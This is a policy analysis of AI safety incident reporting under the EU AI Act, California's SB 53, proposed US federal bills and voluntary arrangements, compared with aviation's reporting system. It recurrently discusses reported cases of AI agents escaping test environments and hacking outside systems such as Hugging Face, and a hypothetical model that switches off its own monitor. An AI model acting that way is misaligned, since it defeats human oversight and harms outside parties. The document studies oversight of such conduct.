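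The Commission sent a second round of questions on 6 November, only to OpenAI and Anthropic and specifically about the incidents. Officials said both companies had told the Commission about the first incidents before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Virkkunen later confirmed that they had also filed incident reports, but she told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

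Her account points to a limit of any incident reporting system. A company can report only the events it has noticed and recognised as reportable, and a regulator who receives reports one at a time cannot tell how many are missing. The Commission tried to fill that gap with its November questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

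KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

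### Whether the Act covers internal models

These proceedings may depend on whether the Act applied to the incidents at all. It covers models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before that point. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents, since they happened during tests. The hardest case is a research model that was only used internally. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that this model had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

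One argument for coverage is that using a model internally can amount to placing it on the market. The Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system to use. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* considers a financial company covered if its staff use its own model to prepare investment recommendations for clients, even though the clients never use the model themselves. The paper places a company outside the rules if its model only helps employees draft internal reports.

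Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act generally covers frontier developers' internal deployments, because these developers build their models into working systems with tools and permissions. It reads the research exemption as ending when any deployment begins, internal or external.

Another argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might similarly treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument seems persuasive for a model that the company has since released, or was already selling when the incident happened. It is weaker for a research model used only inside the company, because the company may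 not be that model's "provider". For such a model, the Commission would probably have to show that the internal use was essential to something the company sells in Europe.

### The example finding under EU rules

The model that switched off its monitor was doing ordinary work, so the company could not easily describe the event as research or testing. Whether the Act covers the model depends on what the work was. If the model was writing code for a chatbot the company sells in Europe, it resembles the investment model in Weil's first example. If it was summarising staff meeting minutes, the Act probably does not cover it. A company whose staff all work in California could also argue that an unreleased model never reached the EU market.

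Even if the Act applies, the company probably has no incident to report. The event caused no death, injury or damage and disrupted no infrastructure. The closest category is the Code's serious cybersecurity breach, which would fit if the model had disabled the monitor to copy its own weights out of the company. Disabling the monitor and continuing the task is unlikely to qualify. California's rules are stricter here, because SB 53's deception category can apply to a near miss.

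The AI Office could still learn of the finding through the model report. A signatory that later releases the model must describe the model's tendencies in that report and explain why the risk of losing control of it is acceptable. It would be hard to do this honestly without mentioning that the model had once switched off its own monitoring. But the report would not be due until the release date, which might be months after the event, and a model that the company never releases needs no report.

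Otherwise, officials would have to ask about the event. If the Act covered the model, the company would have to disclose the event in response to an Article 91 question about monitoring failures, and it could be fined for a misleading answer. An employee could also tell the AI Office through its online reporting tool, but the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects only some of the people who might do so.

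### Regular documents and incident reports

The EU and California systems have almost opposite strengths. The AI Office receives a long, unredacted account of each major model that a signatory releases, and can compare it with the company's previous account and with those of its rivals. Officials can therefore question a company's reasoning before anything goes wrong, and if a sentence about "monitoring reliability" is vague, they can demand the records behind it. However, the account arrives only when the model is released, and the law is least certain about the period before that. California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, but it gives the state only a brief summary and no power to ask for more.

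That advantage depends on having people to read and check the documents. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to Uuk's summary, an open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. It called for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has begun to build some of this capacity. According to etailment, it is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

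## How national governments get information without a reporting law

No federal law in the United States gives AI developers a general duty to report safety incidents. Some agencies collect reports about particular products, such as reports of self-driving car crashes, but these rules do not cover a model that escapes its developer's control inside a lab. This was still the case on 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as legislating because Congress had not. Britain has no such law either. Both governments depend mainly on what companies agree to share, and American officials can also use general investigative powers that predate modern AI.

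### The reporting rule that lasted 15 months

President Joe Biden created a limited federal reporting duty in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that let the president collect information from industries important to national defence.

The order applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

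The order did not require companies to report incidents. A company would have had to disclose that a model switched off a monitor during a red-team test, but not that it did so during ordinary work, which is what happened in the example finding.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, companies would have told the department about any covered training they planned for the next six months, and then answered its written questions within 30 days. The questions might have been the most useful part, because officials could have asked about matters a company had not raised.

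The department never finished the rule. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. A president can quickly create such a duty by executive order or remove one that a predecessor created.

### Testing agreements with government institutes

The main US federal body that tests frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on measuring and reducing risks. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests models before release with developers' consent.

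These agreements mainly give government testers access to models. Testers can learn what a model can do, and they sometimes find dangers that the company missed, but they do not automatically learn what the model has already done inside the company. If the model in the example finding went to CAISI for testing, staff there might discover that it tends to disable monitoring, but only if they tested for that. They would not hear about the original event unless the company told them.

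Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, or stop a release if the tests go badly. The British institute says it is not a regulator and that it aims to publish only some of its results, leaving out proprietary and sensitive material. In May 2024 it published results for five models without naming them. Later that year the two institutes published joint reports on two models they did name, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Both reports came out after the models had been released, so the public could not use them to argue against the releases.

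CAISI's own position is also insecure. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the centre himself, without a statute. A later secretary could presumably close it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) considered H.R. 9363, which would put a similar centre into law.

Also in June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, apparently in response to the models' cyber capabilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

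### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
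2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The reports go only to the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, although the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Even if the signatories kept every promise, the government might learn nothing about a particular incident.

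However, the Accord could give other people better information. A court, a regulator or a Congressional committee could later demand an auditor's written report, and a director who had read it would find it harder to claim ignorance.

The administration chose this approach deliberately. Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House has also opposed state reporting requirements. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the senate, according to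 Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel a company to provide documents, written answers and testimony. It usually does this with a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. In 2023 the FTC sent one to OpenAI that covered false statements by ChatGPT about real people and a leak of users' data.

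The FTC can make such a demand only as part of an investigation into a possible breach of the laws it enforces. Those laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices but set no standard for AI safety. If a company told customers that it monitored all its models continuously, the FTC could investigate whether that was true. It would have less reason to ask about an internal model the company had never mentioned to anyone.

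The FTC can also order companies to file special reports about their business even when it does not suspect a violation. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about the effects of companion chatbots on children. It could arguably use the same power to ask every frontier developer about its safety incidents. This power is probably the closest thing in current federal law to a reporting duty for AI developers, but they have to report only when the commission chooses to use it.

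On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the attack did not prompt it. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the commission may learn a great deal that it does not make public.

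### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

Members of Congress wrote to AI companies repeatedly after the incidents of summer 2026. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped from test environments (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A letter from a member of Congress has no legal force. When Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui requested information about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI answered only some of their questions. The company described new restrictions on its models' internet access during tests and said it was developing automated shutdown, but it left out the log of the attack, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. Casar complained of the company's "unwillingness" to provide the requested information. Mother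 Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) adds that the House request for internal incident logs had a deadline of 24 August and that OpenAI provided some of the logs a week late.

OpenAI had by then let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine records of the attack. Casar replied that giving investigators the company had picked six days of supervised access was not the same as releasing the records publicly. His objection was reasonable because members of Congress could not check the investigators' conclusions against the log. Still, OpenAI gave outsiders more than any federal law required, so its response was not a complete refusal to cooperate.

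Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, had more leverage. On 9 September he opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and supply documents. He asked about every occasion since the company's founding when its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. According to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to judge its models' risks.

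A committee with an open investigation can follow a letter with a subpoena, which a company must obey. If the company refuses, the full House or Senate can vote to refer it for prosecution for contempt, and the Justice Department then decides whether to bring charges. Either chamber can also go to court to enforce the subpoena, which may take months or years. Congress has more freedom than the FTC in what it can ask, because it needs only a subject on which it might legislate.

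The majority party usually controls congressional subpoenas, and Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the party's oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Starting in January 2027, members whose letters OpenAI answered selectively may be able to compel fuller answers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that in late October 20 House Democrats also urged OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on new models until independent oversight existed.

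### The example finding in Washington

No federal AI law requires the company whose model switched off its monitor to tell anyone, so there is no set recipient or deadline for a report. The company could choose to mention the event to CAISI while arranging tests, or to the auditor it hires under the Accord.

Officials could compel an answer if they asked. Hawley's question about compromised test environments would probably not cover the event, because it happened during ordinary work and did not affect an outside system. A broader question, such as whether any model had ever disabled a safety control, would cover it. An employee could tell officials what to ask, but it is uncertain whether federal law would protect that employee. A pending bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is meant to change that.

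### The FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace this arrangement with a legal duty to report. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

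In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. That draft gave developers 15 days to report incidents. By July the deadline was 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, copies most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident but removes two of its limits. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. The Under Secretary could also require more information than the bill lists. If an incident put someone in imminent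 danger, the developer would have to report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The example finding might well be reportable under these terms. The company would no longer have to show deception or connect the event to a possible catastrophe if switching off a monitor counted as "loss of control", a phrase the bill does not define. The company could argue that staff could still have stopped the model at any time, and a regulator could answer that nobody controls a model that can turn off its own monitor.

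The bill would also give the government more material than California receives. Large developers would send quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and could change the schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed. When a developer redacted a published document, it would send the Under Secretary the full version. The largest companies, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to their internal records. At least every six months, this organisation would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the report before officials saw it.

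The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Unlike SB 53's penalty, it would also apply to smaller frontier developers.

#### What would happen to state law

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. State attorneys general could instead choose to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law.

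States would give up some protection in exchange. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements is narrower than SB 53's because it covers only knowingly inaccurate statements in transparency reports. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the loss of state safeguards and added that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

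Trahan changed her position after the election. On 19 November she released an outline under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's reporting, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

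It may be hard to decide which state laws are "more protective". California's law has a weaker deadline than the federal one (15 days rather than 72 hours) but a stronger ban on false statements. Courts would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual clauses.

### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal for federal law in June. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them or having reason to believe they had occurred. The agency would share the reports with other federal bodies and national laboratories, but the public could not obtain them through records requests. Theft of model weights would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, while loss of control would be reportable only if it injured or killed someone. Whether developers had to report the example finding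 would therefore depend on the same test of deception and catastrophic risk as in California.

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control, nobody hurt | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery or reasonable belief |
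| Who receives the report | State Office of Emergency Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A federal agency that Congress would choose |
| State reporting laws | In force | Replaced | Replaced only by a rigorous federal law |

In its framework, Anthropic says that Congress should not displace state law unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures the company proposes. Even then, Anthropic says, federal law should displace only closely related state rules.

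The company later circulated a draft federal bill privately, and the text leaked. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the bill would have barred states from requiring incident reports, published safety plans or independent evaluations. It would also have let the federal government halt a dangerous model only by persuading a single court that the risk was imminent. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving wide discretion to an administration that has been hostile to it, but thinks it should in that case leave the power with the states.

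The draft may be consistent with the published framework, which allows Congress to replace state reporting rules under certain conditions. The dispute is about whether the federal powers in the draft were strong enough to meet those conditions. Wiblin says they were not, because a court order to stop a model would lapse after 45 days and officials would then have to prove their case again. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the section on state law. According to Wiblin, the changes it has described would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a model themselves.

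### Other proposals

On 29 September, the day of the Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), so the Senate never voted on the bill's contents.

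Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote a narrower bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, under which certain developers would report to the Secretary of Commerce. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a broader duty. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists what developers would have to report promptly under her framework, including loss of control over agents and "failures of critical safeguards". The failure of the monitor, a safeguard, in the example finding fits that last category better than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

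### Should sharing stay voluntary?

The Trump administration, the most powerful supporter of voluntary sharing, argues that cooperation lets the government learn about AI without slowing an industry it wants to lead the world. There is some evidence that companies share more when they can set the terms, as four developers did in METR's pilot assessment. A company that expects a fine might have its lawyers write the shortest report the law allows. Voluntary sharing also has support beyond opponents of regulation. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, has sponsored a bill to make voluntary reporting of AI flaws easier.

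The industry's position is more mixed. On the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, repeated the objection to a patchwork of state rules. A single federal duty would answer that objection. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national regulation, and the company's proposals included rules on incident reporting.

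Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that companies will not reliably volunteer information that damages them. In a statement published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said of the summer's first agent escape that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for mandatory reporting.

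Supporters of a reporting duty have the better argument on incidents. OpenAI's handling of the attack log shows how voluntary disclosure can fail even when everyone knows something happened, and a company could much more easily withhold an event like the example finding. Voluntary access seems more valuable for testing models, because officials need the company's technical help and would learn little from a short compulsory report. Congress could require incident reports and leave the testing agreements as they are.

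## How regulators keep, share and publish what developers tell them

Most safety reports become confidential when they reach a regulator. Officials can act on what they read, but other developers, outside researchers and the public learn from it only if officials share it. The main reporting systems are so new that regulators have published almost nothing from them.

### California's confidential reports

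Developers file incident reports and summaries of internal risk with California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through its online portal. The public can report incidents through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The centre, which the Governor of California (2026) describes as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence, presumably handles the reports.

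Summaries of internal risk get the strictest protection. Under SB 53, the office must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know" and protect the summaries from unauthorized access. The law has no matching rule for incident reports, although the office could adopt one.

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request a state agency's documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports under its whistleblower provisions. The California Legislature said that releasing such records could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". That reason weakens once the response is over, but the exemption has no end date, so a newspaper that asks in 2030 for a report from 2026 can still expect a refusal.

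The exemption does not stop a developer from publishing its own report. It covers incident reports only if they go to Cal OES, so it does not cover a warning of imminent danger that a developer sends to a local police force within 24 hours. The police could often withhold that warning, though, under the separate exemption for investigative records.

#### Who else in government may see them

Cal OES and California's Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. They do not need the developer's consent, and SB 53 does not require them to notify the developer.

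SB 53 does not require California officials to share the reports they receive. A legislator who suspects that Cal OES is ignoring a serious report has no right under the law to read it. The law's list of permitted recipients also leaves out other states, foreign governments and other developers, so California officials have no express authority to send a report to their counterparts in New York or Brussels.

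The sharing clause does not mention summaries of internal risk. If a summary suggested that an unreleased model was dangerous, Cal OES would need other legal authority to forward the summary to the federal centre that tests models.

| Record | Open to public records requests | Express power to share within government | Annual public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | No | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |
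| Summary of internal risk | No | No | No |
| Employee's report | No | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |

#### Redactions and annual summaries

Developers decide what to redact from the frameworks and transparency reports they must publish. They must justify each redaction and keep the original for five years, but they don't have to send the original to the state or get an official to approve the redactions. Keeping the original matters mainly if the Attorney General later investigates whether a company hid a trade secret or just something embarrassing.

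From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports, without compromising the employees' confidentiality. Both annual reports go to the Legislature and the Governor and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Cal OES will publish its report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

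These reports will be hard to make both anonymous and useful, because so few companies train frontier models. If Cal OES described an agent that broke into a platform for sharing AI models, informed readers would think of OpenAI. But other developers would learn nothing they could use if Cal OES wrote only that one incident involved deception.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It therefore applies to the model reports and incident reports that developers send to the AI Office, and to their answers to official questions. It protects trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of investigations, national security and legal proceedings.

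Officials must also ask only for data they strictly need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to delete protects companies against leaks, but it could make it harder to compare a new model with one from several years earlier. California's law has no equivalent for the reports that Cal OES holds.

The confidentiality duty does not prevent European authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an arrangement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. This is clearer than SB 53, which does not mention foreign governments.

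People in the EU can request the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation on public access. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. SB 53's exemption has no such public-interest test. An applicant can challenge the Commission's refusal before the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, but would find it hard to win while the Commission was investigating the developer. The AI Act does not require an annual digest of serious incidents involving general-purpose models, so the public could get less information from the EU than from California.

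### Federal records and Exemption 4

Information that a developer gives to a US federal agency may be subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request agency records. Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government.

The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. Lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because the retailers had not shown that publication would cause substantial competitive harm, a test courts had applied since 1974.

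The Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for himself and two other justices, would have kept a requirement of genuine harm to the owner's interests.

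A frontier developer would usually meet the two conditions, because it keeps its internal test results private and agencies commonly promise confidentiality to companies that cooperate. It might have to show that an incident report is "commercial", but courts read that word broadly. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the nuclear industry's regulator withhold safety reports that the industry had voluntarily given it.

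Even when a FOIA exemption covers a record, a 2016 amendment allows the agency to withhold it only if the agency reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Lower courts have disagreed about whether the loss of confidentiality is enough harm by itself. The agency must also release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

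These rules now matter more because federal agencies have started inviting incident reports. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The example finding, in which an internal model switched off its monitor, fits this definition much better than California's. The guidance also covers near misses and sets up channels for sharing both types of event with the three agencies.

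Developers do not have to use these channels. If the company in the example did, the agency could probably use Exemption 4 to withhold its report from a newspaper, but FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

One reason to keep reports confidential is that companies may then write them more candidly. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that the same facts would help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case. If every report became public, lawyers would have good reason to remove the most useful sentences. Hoefer also cites work by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

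SB 53 offers only part of the protection this argument calls for. It exempts reports from public records requests, but it does not stop the Attorney General from using them in court. In November 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A developer will surely remember that lawsuit when deciding how much to write in its next "short and plain statement". That may be acceptable for the sake of holding companies to account, but it means California has given up public access to the reports without gaining much candour.

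Trade secrets and security are stronger reasons for withholding details. They justify removing particular passages from a report, but not keeping the existence of an incident secret forever. The security concern usually fades once developers have fixed the flaw that the report describes.

Secrecy also removes an outside check on the regulator. If Cal OES misreads a report or leaves it in a queue, journalists and independent researchers cannot find out by reading the file. They also cannot compare a company's confidential account with its public one. Officials could, but they would need the time and expertise.

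The harm to other developers may be greater. Suppose the company in the example concludes that its model deceived it and reports this to California. Another lab may use a monitor with the same weakness. SB 53 does not require anyone to warn that lab, which might wait a year for an annual summary with little information about the cause. Since 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have had an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This may help members, but other companies and the public cannot see what they share.

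This is an awkward result for SB 53, whose purpose *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as generating more evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. The law followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that recommended a system for reporting adverse events. State officials can use confidential evidence to inform policy, but researchers and other governments can do little with it unless it is shared with them.

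### How aviation separates reports from lessons

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood when to descend, and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

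The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the FAA received their reports and could also suspend their licences. The following year the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over handling the reports. The FAA still pays for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System to report mistakes and close calls. Analysts read the reports, remove anything that identifies the people involved and send the identifying part of the form back to whoever filed it. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. NASA then publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database and discusses some in a monthly newsletter.

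The FAA cannot use these reports to punish the people who file them. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets other conditions, such as having no recent violations. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year in recent years.

The number of reports is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when they trust the recipient. It does not show how many mistakes go unreported, and NASA warns users that voluntary reports cannot measure how common a hazard is. Still, a pilot can read about another airline's close call without knowing which airline it was. This is good reason to doubt that regulators must choose between getting candid reports and letting the public learn from them.

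Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The board investigates and publishes a report that usually names the airline and explains the probable cause.

SB 53 almost reverses this arrangement. Most events that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophe, yet the state keeps those reports secret and publishes only an anonymous summary. Near misses, which aviation handles in confidence so that people will volunteer them, mostly fall outside the law. The new federal channels are closer to NASA's system because they invite reports of near misses, but they depend on companies volunteering to report on themselves, whereas NASA hears directly from pilots, who do not need their airline's permission.

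Because there are so few frontier developers, AI regulators can't fully copy NASA's practice of publishing anonymous accounts of incidents. An account of a near-collision on a runway might match thousands of flights, but an account of an escaped AI agent might match only one company. Regulators could deal with this by publishing only the technical lesson, without the story around it, soon after developers have fixed the flaw. When someone has died, the case for naming the company and publishing a full investigation seems as strong as it is for an airline.

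### Who reads the reports

As of early December 2026, neither Cal OES nor the Attorney General appears to have published the number of reports California has received, and the portal's page gives no count. The number of Cal OES staff who read the reports is not public either. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* lists an account of the cybersecurity centre's spending and activities for the 2023–24 financial year, so a later edition might show what the state spends on this work.

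Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* raised the question of whether an emergency office would know what to do with a report of deceptive behaviour by an AI system. The office has since hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*. Another contributor to that report has gone to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for a small group of experts. Almost a year after the duty to report began, Ziosi treats how officials should sort incoming information about incidents as an open design choice.

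The European Commission has not released the incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed, and it does not appear to have published a total number of reports. Its AI Office has 40 safety staff. New York's reporting duty has not yet begun.

California may soon receive more safety information from developers. In September 2026 Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the agencies' recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development. CalMatters reported that the deadline for incident reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators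 would have to pass these changes, and they can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

Under the same proposals, licensed auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could then check a company's summary against evidence from outside the company, which SB 53 does not let them do. They would need enough staff to make these checks. CalMatters mentions a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster.

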